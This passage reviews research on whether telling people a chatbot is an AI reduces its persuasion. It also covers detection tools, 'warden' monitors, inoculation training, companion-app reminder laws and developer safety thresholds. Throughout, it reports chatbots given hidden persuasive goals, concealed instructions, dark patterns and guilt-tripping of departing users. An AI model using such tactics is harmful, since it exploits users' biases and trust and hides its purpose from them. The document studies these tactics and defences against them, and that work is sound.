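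People who thought Jessie was human were more likely to donate, with an odds ratio of about 1.6. This is weak evidence that the belief made them more generous, because the researchers did not assign beliefs at random. How well the conversation went could have influenced both the belief and the donation. One participant decided Jessie was a bot because it "kept asking repeatedly" and would not accept an answer, which would put people off donating whether they thought Jessie was a bot or a human.

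Shi and colleagues then looked only at people whose belief matched the name they saw, and found fewer donations with "Jessie (bot)" than with "Jessie". This comparison has the same problem. People who saw the plain name were included only if they found the chatbot convincingly human, so they had probably had better conversations than most. People who saw the bot label could believe it even if the conversation was poor.

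They also found that personal questions, such as whether the donor had children, worked better on people who thought Jessie was human. Again, the researchers did not randomise this belief. But an appeal based on personal interest would plausibly be less persuasive when it comes from a machine.

### Lower ratings for the same words

People often rate a text lower when they think an AI wrote it. Noels, Rogiers and colleagues give several examples in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of research published up to October 2025. Teigen and colleagues found that readers judged identical arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as written by an AI rather than a human, especially a human expert. Palmer and Spirling found that readers' preference for political arguments dropped slightly when they thought an AI wrote them. In a study by Karinshak and colleagues, people disliked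 vaccine messages labelled as AI-written, even though the messages were highly effective.

These studies mostly measured what people thought of a text, not whether it changed their minds, and Böhm and colleagues found that the two can differ. Readers who knew that advice came from an AI thought its source less competent, but they rated the advice just as highly and were just as willing to use or share it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, people likewise put less trust in replies about their quarrels when these were labelled as AI, but followed them just as much.

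*Sensed but Not Told* describes the same pattern in research on online content, where disclosure changes how people evaluate content more readily than what they select or share. It cites a study by Gamage and colleagues in which labels on synthetic social media posts changed what people believed about AI's involvement but had little effect on their engagement with the posts.

The pattern has exceptions. Noels and colleagues report that Schneiders and colleagues found people more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than on a lawyer's, but only when they did not know who had written it. Participants only stated their willingness and did not have to act on the advice.

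### Why identity labels sometimes matter

The experiments differ in several ways, so it is hard to say why an AI label cut one chatbot's sales by four fifths but did not reduce another's.

| Experiment | What people thought without the AI label | Format | Outcome | Difference the AI label made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Nearly all knew it was a chatbot | Text chat, two rounds compulsory | Attitude | Probably under 2 points |
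| Gallegos and colleagues | Mixed or unsure | One message to read | Attitude | Probably under 2 points |
| Boissin and colleagues | Many took the "expert" for a human | Text chat | Belief | Not significant |
| Ballot and colleagues | They were talking to a human | Text chat | Belief | About 7 points of change instead of 13 |
| *Machines vs. Humans* | Presumably that the caller was human | Phone call | Purchase | About 80% fewer purchases |
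| Xu and colleagues | Presumably that the caller was human | Phone call | Response to the call | About 11% fewer responses |

A label is unlikely to affect people who already believe the information on it. This could explain the result for the British chatbot, and it fits the telephone experiments, where a human-sounding voice had presumably misled many people. But new information is not enough to make a label work. Most of Gallegos and colleagues' readers learned something new from the AI label, and the message still persuaded them.

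Whether people can leave may matter more. In an invented example, 80 of 100 customers listen to a whole sales pitch and one in eight of them buys, which makes ten sales. If an AI notice reduces the number who listen to 20, and one in eight of them still buys, the company can expect 2.5 sales, a fall of 75 per cent. An experiment that kept all 100 people on the line would find no effect from the notice.

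Hang-ups cannot explain all of the drop reported in *Machines vs. Humans*, because Luo and colleagues still found a drop after accounting for them. But customers who didn't hang up but had a shorter call may also have heard less of the pitch. The smaller loss after a late disclosure fits this explanation, because by then customers had heard most of the pitch.

Telling people they are dealing with a machine can reduce purchases even when it would not change attitudes. People can weigh an argument about college sport without trusting its author. But a buyer depends on the seller to describe the product honestly and sort out any problems later, so it is reasonable to care more about who or what is selling. If customers thought a machine would be worse at this, they had a reason not to buy even if they accepted everything it said.

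Whether people read static text or hold a dialogue explains less about when labels matter. Labels had no clear effect with the messages that Gallegos and colleagues used or in two of the three text chats, and the chat in which the label did matter closely resembled one in which it did not. The format may matter mainly because it affects what people already know, since a chatbot's instant, polished replies show that it is a machine, while readers of a paragraph can't be sure who wrote it.

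The kind of appeal may also matter. Gallegos and colleagues, Boissin and colleagues, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr all found no effect when the text relied on facts and evidence. Gallegos and colleagues think that such text is credible whoever wrote it, and expect a label to weaken an appeal more if it sounds more human. If they are right, these experiments provide little evidence about whether a label weakens flattery or a guilt trip. The users who stayed to answer a clingy AI companion knew that it was a machine, but nobody compared them with users who thought it was a person.

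### Telling people whose side the machine is on

People may care less about whether they are talking to a machine than about whose interests it serves. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested a warning about political slant. In the winter of 2025–26, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4.1 and had instructions to argue truthfully for the view most economists share.

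Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources on the other party's side. The strongest version added a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among participants who saw no warning, and by 0.86 among those who saw the strongest one, so the warning reduced the chatbot's influence by 28 per cent. It also reduced the share of firm believers who completely reversed their view from 34.4 to 22.1 per cent.

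A vaguer notice, which mentioned only that models have biases and that companies try to correct them, reduced persuasion significantly less than the warnings about the other party did. People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more instead of losing interest, as did those who had read the British chatbot's instructions.

The warning did not truly disclose intent, because it did not describe the chatbot's instructions. In this case, it also made people less likely to give up a mistaken belief. Suspicion can evidently reduce a chatbot's influence whether or not that influence is harmful, and a political opponent could use the same kind of warning against an honest chatbot.

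Telling shoppers about the chatbot's goal did not clearly make them less likely to choose the books it promoted. In another part of their experiment, Salvi and colleagues warned people in advance that the chatbot would promote some of the books and labelled each of those books "Sponsored". Of these shoppers, 55.5 per cent still chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2 per cent of those who had neither the warning nor the labels. The difference of 5.7 percentage points was not statistically significant. Its margin of error extends to a reduction of about 12 points, which is little more than a third of the 34 points that persuasion had added to the effect of listing those books first.

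One possible reason is that the shoppers learned less than Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants. They knew the chatbot would promote some products, which people expect in a shop, but they did not see instructions telling it to change their minds and hide that it was doing so. They may also have understood the notice and not cared, because the book was free and the sponsored books were no worse on average than the others.

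But many shoppers do not seem to have connected the labels with the chatbot's advice. The labels were in plain sight, yet when the researchers later asked shoppers whether the system had favoured any products, and which ones, they scored only 35.1 per cent for accuracy. When the researchers named the sponsored books, people who had seen the warning and labels gave up their book for a dollar about as often as those who had not, so learning of the sponsorship seems to have surprised them just as much.

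## Why knowing it is a machine does not stop the effect

An AI label doesn't change the conversation, so it can protect people only by changing how they treat what the chatbot writes. According to the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke, writing in 1994, people can undo an unwanted influence on their judgement only if they are aware of the bias, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their response to do so. Wilson and colleagues restate these conditions in their later paper on anchoring.

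For an AI label to protect someone, four premises must therefore hold:

1. The label contains something the person did not already know or have in mind.
2. This gives them a reason to discount what the chatbot writes.
3. They can tell which of their judgements the chatbot has affected, in which direction and by how much.
4. They are able to correct that judgement.

### Something new, and a reason to discount

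In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's British experiment, 98 per cent of the people who saw no label knew they had talked to a chatbot, so the label could inform about 2 per cent at most. Even if it had made all of those people ignore the chatbot, the average shift of 12.6 points would have fallen by about a quarter of a point, far too little for the experiment to detect. The fact that almost everyone knew without the label is enough to explain why it had no detectable effect.

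The British label made no measurable difference, even though it stayed on screen throughout the chat and could have reminded people who knew they were talking to a machine but weren't thinking about it.

Most of the readers in Gallegos and colleagues' study did learn something from the label, so the second premise is more likely to be the one that is wrong. Knowing that an AI wrote an argument about paying student athletes is not an obvious reason to believe it less, because readers still don't know who used the AI to write it or what that person wanted.

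Even a stated financial interest may not motivate people to discount what they are told. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) cites a study in which more than 90 per cent of patients had little or no worry about researchers' financial ties to drug companies. Disclosure can increase trust if people take it as a sign of honesty. Cain's doctoral dissertation cites research in which many people accepted that such ties might affect doctors in general, but few could imagine them affecting their own doctor. People might make the same exception for a chatbot they use every day.

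### Direction and size

Suppose a chatbot has made someone's estimate of a fair price $100 too high, and they lower it to compensate. The correction helps only if it is less than twice the error. Taking off $150 leaves the estimate $50 too low, which is an improvement, but taking off $250 leaves it $150 too low, which is worse than not correcting it. Someone who misjudges the direction and raises the estimate also makes the error bigger. A person can't tell from an AI label which way the chatbot has moved their estimate or by how much.

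Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010) quotes Wilson and Brekke's survey of earlier experiments, in which awareness of a bias sometimes removed it, sometimes led people to correct too little or too much, and sometimes had no effect. For example, people who have just been thinking about kindness tend to rate a stranger as kinder. When they realise that something arbitrary made them think about kindness, they often overcompensate and rate the stranger as less kind than they normally would. A user who rejects a chatbot's good advice because it came from a machine may be overcompensating too.

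Anchoring most clearly contradicts the third premise, since Wilson and colleagues' students still followed the anchor after a warning that described the effect. Learning that someone chose the number to mislead may not help either. Cain describes an unpublished experiment in which 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States, then 281 million, after considering a figure 50 per cent too high or too low. Some were told that the figure came from a person who wanted high answers, and others that it came from a person who wanted low answers, that it was random, or that its source might have wanted either. Answers after high and low anchors still differed by about 0.7 standard deviations, and the notices had no significant effect.

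This was a weak test because two anchors and four notices left only about 14 students in each combination. Some combinations also made little sense, such as a very low anchor from someone who supposedly wanted high answers.

### Correcting without other information

People also need something to correct their judgement with. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) studied this in an experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, and Cain's dissertation gives the full figures. Students acting as estimators guessed the value of jars of coins and earned more for accurate guesses. For each jar, they first received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined it closely, then saw it for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. In two other groups, advisers earned more when the guess was too high, and the estimators were told of this conflict of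 interest in only one of those groups.

| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average gap between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Average error of the guess | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Advisers exaggerated more when the estimators knew about the conflict of interest, raising their suggestions by $4.00. Estimators discounted the suggestions by only about $2.50 more, an increase that was not statistically significant. Their guesses were less accurate than when the conflict was hidden.

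But the jars are an awkward example because people tended to underestimate their value even with honest advice. The inflated suggestions brought the average guess to $18.14, almost exactly the jars' true average of $18.16, though individual guesses were further off because they were more scattered. Cain and colleagues later repeated the experiment with 261 people and the sale prices of local houses, and gave the estimators much better information. The estimators discounted conflicted advice significantly more after disclosure, but they still earned less than when the conflict was hidden.

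Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why the advisers exaggerated more. They may have expected the estimators to discount the advice, or they may have felt that exaggerating was acceptable once the listener had been warned. Neither motive presumably applies to a chatbot, but a company that has to display a notice could keep adjusting its chatbot until sales recover, which would have much the same result. The British experiment could not have detected this, because its bot behaved the same way whichever notice people saw.

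Some experiments on conflicts of interest are less discouraging. Cain and Banker argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020) that disclosure works best in lab experiments where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's more effective notice came close to that level of clarity because it quoted the order to conceal the bot's goal.

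People may also distrust advice and still find it hard to refuse. In another experiment that Loewenstein, Cain and Sah describe, advisers recommended one of two prize draws. Some advisers got a prize themselves only if the other person picked the worse draw. Of the people advised to pick the worse draw, 52 per cent did so when the adviser hid this conflict of interest and 81 per cent when the adviser disclosed it. Those told of the conflict trusted the advice less, but they felt more pressure to help the adviser and worried that refusing would look like an accusation. They were far less likely to comply when someone else secretly told them of the conflict.

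If people feel a similar obligation to machines, a chatbot could sell more by mentioning its sales target. None of the chatbot experiments described here tested this.

### Defaults that work when announced

A default is the option people get if they do nothing, and it works without a speaker. In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) asked Carnegie Mellon alumni and *New York Times* readers to fill in an imaginary directive for their end-of-life medical care. The form had answers already ticked, favouring either comfort or a longer life. Some people learned about the pre-ticked answers before they started and others only afterwards.

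Among people who did not know in advance, 46.9 per cent of answers about specific treatments favoured comfort when comfort was the default, compared with 30.2 per cent when the default was a longer life. Among those who knew, the figures were 50.7 and 41.2 per cent. Telling people in advance therefore cut the default's effect from about 17 percentage points to about 10.

These people seem to have met most of the conditions for correcting a bias. They knew about the default, could see which choice it favoured, and could change any answer by ticking another box and adding their initials. They also knew that other participants had received the opposite default, so they had no reason to take theirs as a recommendation. When those who had known from the start later filled in a blank form, a gap of about 8 points remained. They may have repeated their earlier answers, which would be an effect of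 commitment rather than of the default.

But the default did not change people's overall goal. More than three quarters chose comfort whichever version they received. Many people may have already had a settled view about suffering but not about dialysis, so they had no earlier answer about dialysis to return to. Knowing about an influence does little to help people who can't tell what they would have chosen without it.

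Later experiments used real stakes. In *Transparency and nudging*, Michaelsen (2024) lists several with charity donations, including one by Bruns and colleagues. Michaelsen says the dominant conclusion is that transparency does not change a nudge's outcome, but challenges it on methodological grounds. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (2025), a meta-analysis of 23 publications, found that transparency had a positive effect on behaviour.

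These results probably do not carry over to every chatbot. Nudges usually promote things that many people approve of, such as giving to charity. People who approve of the aim have no reason to resist, but a shopper who learns that a chatbot is pushing an overpriced warranty does. Still, the research on defaults shows that an influence can work even after it is disclosed, and even when nobody is pretending to be human or taking on any other persona.

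### Treating machines like people

The oldest explanation specific to machines is that people respond to them socially without thinking. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by looking for keywords and turning the user's sentences into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was a program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

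Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon developed this idea in *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), drawing on the experiments with helpful and flattering computers. They argued that cues such as language and turn-taking trigger habits people have learned with other people. Their participants agreed that computers are not human and that nobody should treat them as if they were. The theory, known as "computers are social actors", therefore predicts that labelling a chatbot as a machine will not stop the effect, because people already know it is one and their reaction does not depend on that knowledge. Removing the human-like cues should work better.

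If people respond without thinking, distraction should also matter. In a 2010 experiment by E.-J. Lee, people liked a flattering computer more than one that made generic comments, but were more suspicious of its claims. The suspicion disappeared when they had a second task at the same time.

One of the theory's founding results has since failed to replicate. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the 1994 study in which people were polite to a computer that asked for feedback on itself. Participants read facts about American culture on a computer, took a test, and watched the computer praise its own teaching. They then rated the computer, either on the same machine or on an identical one in the next room.

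The original study had ten people in each group, and the average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other. Heyselaar tested 132 people and got an average of 5.7 on both. Heyselaar's experiment could have missed a difference of up to about 0.3 standard deviations, but the original difference was about 1.5.

Heyselaar mentions that participants may have assumed the two computers were connected, and so were polite on both. Both averages are close to the rating that people who were being polite gave in the original study, which fits this possibility. But comparing American students in the 1990s with Dutch students in 2022 provides weak evidence.

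Heyselaar's preferred explanation is that people treat only new technology socially. In one study Heyselaar cites, people chatted with a bot for three weeks and found it less likeable and less believable each time. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, a later preprint, reports that adults under 30 no longer respond socially to computers, while those aged 43 to 51 still do. The older group belongs to roughly the same generation as the students in the original experiment. However, Heyselaar's list of technologies that were no longer new includes a text chatbot from 2003, when few people had used any chatbot.

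*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) argues that the theory holds for chatbots because they are still emerging and give richer social cues than a desktop computer. If novelty matters, the response should fade as people get used to chatbots, but if the cues matter, it should grow as voices and faces become more lifelike.

A recent experiment partly supports the importance of cues. Huo, Li and Lin (2026), in *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust*, showed 536 people in China a video about sleep, always labelled "AI-generated". The presenter looked, behaved and spoke in either a more or a less human-like way. The more human-like version gave people a stronger sense that someone was present. It had no significant direct effect on their trust in the information, but a statistical analysis found an indirect effect, in which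 a stronger sense of presence was linked to finding the presenter more credible, and that was linked to greater trust. Huo and colleagues measured presence, credibility and trust at the same moment, so the order is an assumption. The two videos also differed in length.

Cheng and colleagues similarly found that a warmer style did not make a chatbot's sycophantic advice more convincing. People seem to respond socially to chatbots labelled as machines, but this may affect their manners more than their beliefs.

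### Trusting the machine because it is one

S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher, proposed another mental shortcut, the machine heuristic. It is the belief that machines can be trusted because they are objective and accurate and do not gossip or hold grudges. In 2019 Sundar and Jinyoung Kim reported that people who held this belief strongly were more willing to give their credit-card number to a machine travel agent than to a human one. Telling such people that they are talking to a machine can therefore make them trust it more.

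The experiments on labels did not find the average increase in a chatbot's influence that the machine heuristic predicts. Gallegos and colleagues' readers moved slightly less, if anything, when they thought the author was an AI. But an average near zero could hide opposite reactions. Suppose half of the readers trust machines more than people and move 2 points further because of the label, while the other half distrust machines and move 2 points less. The average effect would be zero even though the label affected everyone. Researchers could check this by measuring people's trust in machines beforehand and comparing the label's effect at each level of trust.

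### Arguments that do not need a speaker

A label may also fail to make a chatbot less persuasive because the chatbot's argument is valid, and validity does not depend on who makes the argument. If a chatbot shows someone that a yearly gym membership costs more than paying for each visit they make, the arithmetic is correct whoever did it, so there is no bias to correct.

This explains why labels had so little effect on messages full of facts and evidence. But users cannot check most facts in a conversation the way they can check a sum, so the source still matters.

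In the British experiment, learning the bot's instructions halved the effect, which was a bigger difference than learning that it was a bot had made. This suggests that people were relying to some extent on the source, and not only on the strength of the arguments. Once they knew the instructions, they may have begun to doubt the facts or to wonder what the bot had left out.

### Recognising a purpose

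Marian Friestad and Peter Wright's persuasion knowledge model (1994) best explains why the two notices differed. They proposed that people learn over their lives what persuaders want, which tactics they use and how to respond. This knowledge has little effect until something brings it to mind, and then the same words take on a different meaning. For example, a compliment on a jacket is pleasant from a stranger on the bus, but the wearer hears it as a sales tactic when it comes from the person selling the jacket.

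The seller's purpose changes the meaning, whether the seller is a human or a machine. Telling listeners "This is an AI" does not tell them whether it is selling, teaching or checking spelling. Telling them "This AI has instructions to make you support the policy" gives them a reason to discount what it says and shows them in which direction, so it helps with the second premise and part of the third. It still does not tell them how far their views have already moved.

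Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured persuasion knowledge after the chat, on a seven-point scale. The identity label did not raise it (−0.14, not statistically significant), while adding the bot's intent and instructions raised it by 0.71 points, about half a standard deviation. The measure was exploratory, and people answered it after giving their opinion of the policy, so it cannot prove that the awareness caused the smaller shift. Some people may have guessed the study's purpose from the later questions.

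Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also cite advertising research that found disclosure adds little when the intent to persuade is already obvious. This fits the weak effect of the warning that Salvi and colleagues gave shoppers.

### Which explanation fits which bias

Anchoring persists mainly because people fail to correct for it. The source of the number hardly matters, and people who know about the number still cannot feel how far it has shifted their judgment. Defaults and framing seem to work similarly, at least when people have no settled preference.

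Social habits better explain why people reply politely to clingy companion chatbots, and perhaps why they answer a chatbot's personal questions. They may also explain why Song and colleagues' participants felt pressure from three agents that made the same arguments as a single agent. Trust in machines fits people's deference to a chatbot's expertise. It also fits their response to flattery, since sycophantic approval had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. When a chatbot presents one-sided facts, people respond partly to the arguments and partly to a source whose purpose they do not know.

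These matches are tentative, because researchers have mostly tested one bias at a time with different labels, people and tasks. A better experiment would test the same people on several biases while randomly varying four things: whether they think the other party is a human or an AI, how human-like its manner is, whether they know its purpose, and whether what it offers is relevant to the decision. The table shows how each change should affect the chatbot's influence if one explanation accounted for all of it.

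| Explanation | AI instead of human | Less human-like manner | Purpose revealed | Irrelevant content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social habits | No change | Weaker | Little change | Little change |
| Machine heuristic | Stronger | No change, or stronger | Little change | Little change |
| Force of the arguments | No change | No change | No change | Much weaker |
| Persuasion knowledge | No change | No change | Weaker | Little change |
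| Failure to correct | No change | No change | Little change | Little change |

Without the last column, the explanation that strong arguments persuade people and the explanation that people fail to correct their judgments would predict almost the same results. An irrelevant number can still act as an anchor, even though irrelevant facts don't support any conclusion.

The experiment would have to use short written exchanges or a convincing pretence, since people recognise a chatbot too easily in an ordinary chat. It would also need thousands of participants. In the British study, people's ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 25 points. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a label effect one tenth that size, or 2.5 points, takes about 1,600 people with the label and 1,600 without. To find out whether the label works differently once people know the chatbot's purpose, researchers would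 need about four times as many people in total, or nearly 13,000, for each bias they measured separately.

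## Warnings, detection tools and legal rules

An AI label doesn't show users what the chatbot is for or what it is doing to them. Other protections are meant to point out tactics as they occur, prepare people in advance or restrict what companies may build. But a detection tool has to be able to recognise manipulation, and a legal ban works only if somebody can prove a breach.

### Flagging tactics during the conversation

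*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested DISARM, an interface that labels a chatbot's tactics while the user is talking to it. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warns that it could be manipulative and identifies the pressure in that reply as emotional, cognitive or social. From then on, a small tag appears under every reply that contains a tactic. Clicking on the reply highlights the relevant phrase and shows the name of the tactic, how it may affect the user and what hidden incentive it may serve. Users can also open a summary of the whole conversation, laid out like a nutrition label.

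The researchers had 488 Americans choose a topic they were unsure about, such as managing their money. Each person exchanged seven to ten messages with an agent that tried to steer them towards a harmful belief, such as one favouring high-risk financial decisions. Agreement with that belief rose by 15.3 points out of 100 among people without DISARM and by 3.3 points, or 78 per cent less, among people with it. The 12-point difference has a margin of error of about 4 points.

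The 78 per cent figure is less certain than the difference between the groups. Participants chose from statements they had rated low, and low ratings tend to rise a little when people answer again. If some of the increase in both groups had nothing to do with the agent, DISARM blocked more than 78 per cent of its influence. But, as in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, some participants may have wanted to report that the chatbot had failed.

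Users argued against the agent's claims in 28.4 per cent of their messages, but challenged its motives in only 4.6 per cent and went along with it in 40.5 per cent. They thought much less of the agent's ethics than people without DISARM did, but the difference in willingness to act on its advice was smaller. The researchers worry that such a tool could become a "protective honeypot", which makes it seem safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot.

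The agent planned its tactic before each reply and the interface displayed that plan, so DISARM did not have to detect anything and the study has no false-alarm rate. A company with a hidden goal would be unlikely to disclose such a plan, so a real tool would have to detect the tactic from the text. The researchers tried this on 100 replies, which two of them and a language model labelled separately. They measured agreement with kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.35 to 0.49 between the two researchers, and 0.01 to 0.11 between the model and the researchers. DISARM's result is therefore an estimate of what accurate warnings could achieve, if a tool could produce them.

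According to *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), earlier methods could not detect from a single conversation whether a model was targeting a weakness the user had disclosed. An offer of easy credit, for example, looks the same whether a chatbot makes it to everyone or only to people who have mentioned their debts.

*AI Watchdog* tested a tool that does read the text. A cartoon dog sits beside the chat and barks when a separate language model detects a dark pattern. The 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot instructed to use a dark pattern in 10 of its 28 replies. The table shows how often participants then did what the chatbot steered them to do.

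| What participants got | Followed the chatbot's steer |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| A briefing on dark patterns beforehand | 60.0% |
| The briefing, plus writing an example of one | 59.3% |
| A warning whenever the tool detected one | 53.7% |
| The same warning, with a compulsory written reply | 63.0% |

Only the warning without a compulsory reply made a statistically significant difference. The clearest case was a choice between two hotels. Half of the people without help picked the one the chatbot had praised, although it was more expensive and had lower ratings. Only 13 per cent of those who got that warning did so. Most of the other decisions were about whether to accept a suggestion that might have been good, so rejecting it was not always better. The warnings also did not make people better at spotting dark patterns. Across all groups, 80 per cent of participants never flagged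 one.

In the two groups that saw warnings, the tool raised about four alerts on the 18 replies that were supposed to be clean, and missed about one of the ten planned dark patterns. If the script is correct about which replies were clean, nearly a third of the tool's alerts were false. Human coders who checked a sample found dark patterns in only 2 per cent of the supposedly clean replies, so unplanned manipulation explains few of those alerts.

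Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, measured the effects of such mistakes. Their 120 participants made four decisions with an AI's help, such as which of two candidates to hire and which of three funds to invest in. In two of them, the AI had a hidden goal. Some participants also had a "warden", a second, weaker model that read the conversation and sent them private advice. Participants made the decision the manipulative AI was steering them towards 65.4 per cent of the time without a warden and 30.4 per cent of the time with one. But the warden also made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the right decision with an honest AI. In the investment task, for example, it sometimes treated honest advice to maximise the expected return as possible manipulation.

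Whether a warden is worth having depends on how common manipulation is. Let *p* be the share of conversations in which the AI is manipulative, and suppose that a bad decision costs the same in either kind of conversation. The warden then does more good than harm if

35.0*p* > 8.6(1 − *p*)

which is true when *p* is above about 20 per cent. If falling for a manipulative AI costs more than ignoring an honest one, the warden is worthwhile at a lower share. Some of its false alarms were also fairly harmless, since people who refused an honest coding assistant access to a folder usually offered it the particular files it needed. On the other hand, these participants met a manipulative AI in half of their conversations. Someone who hardly ever meets one will get mostly false alarms, and may stop reading the warnings.

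### Teaching people what to expect

Training would avoid the problem of detection if people could learn to recognise tactics themselves. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) traces the idea of inoculation to the psychologist William McGuire, who compared it to vaccination in 1961. People are exposed to a weakened form of a persuasive message so that they can resist the full-strength version later.

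A plain warning may help a good deal even without practice. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a model that tried to change their views. Some first read a paragraph explaining that language models can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may selectively present one side of an issue. In the two experiments combined, this warning reduced how much people's attitudes changed by about half (plausible range 37 to 60 per cent). It did not significantly reduce their trust in AI in general.

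In one of the experiments, some participants also learned which side the model would take, but this had no detectable effect beyond that of the general warning. People may not need to know a chatbot's exact goal, as long as something makes them consider that it might have one, which an AI label does not do.

The warning halved the average change, a reduction of only about 2 points out of 100. The model nearly always argued against people's starting position, and people who start near one end of a scale tend to drift towards the middle even if nothing persuades them. Orchinik and Rand therefore caution that the total change is not a clean measure of persuasion, though the comparison between people with and without the warning is.

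*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a more active kind of training, in which people play the part of a language model being trained. Their odds of being persuaded by an AI afterwards were 42 per cent lower than those of a control group. If, hypothetically, half of the control group had been persuaded, about 37 per cent of the trained group would have been. Trained participants responded differently to ethical requests and potentially malicious ones, so the training did not seem to make them refuse everything.

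The briefings in *AI Watchdog* look less successful. Compliance was about 12 percentage points lower with each briefing, but each briefed group had only 30 people, too few to distinguish a reduction of that size from chance.

It is much less clear how long such protection lasts. Orchinik and Rand measured attitudes straight after the conversation, so they could not tell whether people would forget the warning within a week. The most encouraging long-term result comes from social media. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, 2026) reports that British Instagram users who had seen a 19-second video about emotional manipulation were 21 percentage points better than others at identifying such manipulation in a news headline, an effect that persisted for five months. However, *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer*, a Faunalytics summary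 of other research, describes modest protection that fades fairly quickly without reinforcement.

Identifying a tactic in a headline is also easier than resisting it when a chatbot uses it and adapts to each reply. People may also stop looking for a tactic while they can still name it. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 7,286 people in which inoculation made them better at recognising emotional manipulation but not at telling true claims from false ones, unless they also got a prompt to think about accuracy.

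### Reminders that a companion is not human

Two American states require companion apps to repeat the AI label. Under a New York law in force since November 2025, operators must tell users at the start of a conversation that they are not communicating with a human, and repeat this at least every three hours if the conversation continues. The opening notice is required no more than once a day. California's law, in effect since January 2026, requires a reminder every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break, for users the operator knows are minors. Adults must get a notice only if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, while California lets injured users sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

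The argument for reminders is that people can stop thinking about something they know. A teenager who has spent four hours with an affectionate character may no longer be thinking of it as software, and a reminder gives them a chance to stop. Reminders are also easy to add and don't depend on detecting anything. The experiments in which AI labels had no effect don't refute this argument, because they involved short conversations with people who had no attachment to the chatbot.

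But a reminder could hurt the people who rely on a companion most. If someone confides in a chatbot because they have nobody else, a notice that no human is listening would confirm how alone they are just as they open up. They might feel worse, or stop before the chatbot has suggested where to get help. The evidence for this is indirect. 404 Media reports that some attached users suffered mental health crises when Replika made its companions less romantic in 2023, but that change was much more drastic than a notice because it altered the companions themselves.

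Reminding users that a chatbot is a machine might also strengthen their attachment to it. People who confide in a chatbot because it cannot judge them or gossip may find the reminder reassuring. To settle the question, researchers would have to randomly assign long-term users to receive reminders or not, then measure their loneliness and distress as well as their time on the app.

Reminders don't stop chatbots from guilt-tripping users. Someone who chats for half an hour every night would see New York's notice at the start, but the companion could still guilt-trip them when they try to leave. 404 Media describes an app, Cute AI, that makes departing users choose between "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". Joshi and colleagues recommend that companies stop using guilt or simulated distress when users end a conversation, and that they show users how much time and money they have spent.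 A rule against guilt trips would help isolated users without telling them anything painful.

### What developers test for

Developers can also look for manipulation before they release a model. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to the dangers that its safety policy covers, alongside help with weapons and cyberattacks. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the version in force since April 2026, sets a critical capability level, a threshold at which a model without extra safeguards could cause severe harm. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale as a result.

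If tests suggest that a model is getting close to the threshold, the company assesses the risk and draws up a response plan. A model that has reached the threshold needs a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before external release. The company may take into account whether rival models are equally capable and less well protected, since its release would then add less risk.

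Google DeepMind calls this threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. The framework doesn't specify how large a change in belief would count. It covers only misuse that could cause large-scale harm, so a chatbot that persuades customers to buy an overpriced warranty would be far below the threshold, as would a companion chatbot that keeps one person up at night.

The company bases its tests, including those of Gemini 3 Pro, on the studies by Akbulut and colleagues. King (2026) stresses in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict what happens in the real world, and that success at manipulation in one domain did not predict success in another. A model that passes a test on investments could therefore still be good at manipulating people about something else. The company plans to extend its research to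 audio, video and models that act on a user's behalf.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories tracked by its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart to Google DeepMind's policy. It said it would instead deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should influence people only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument, not by exploiting psychological weaknesses or biases.

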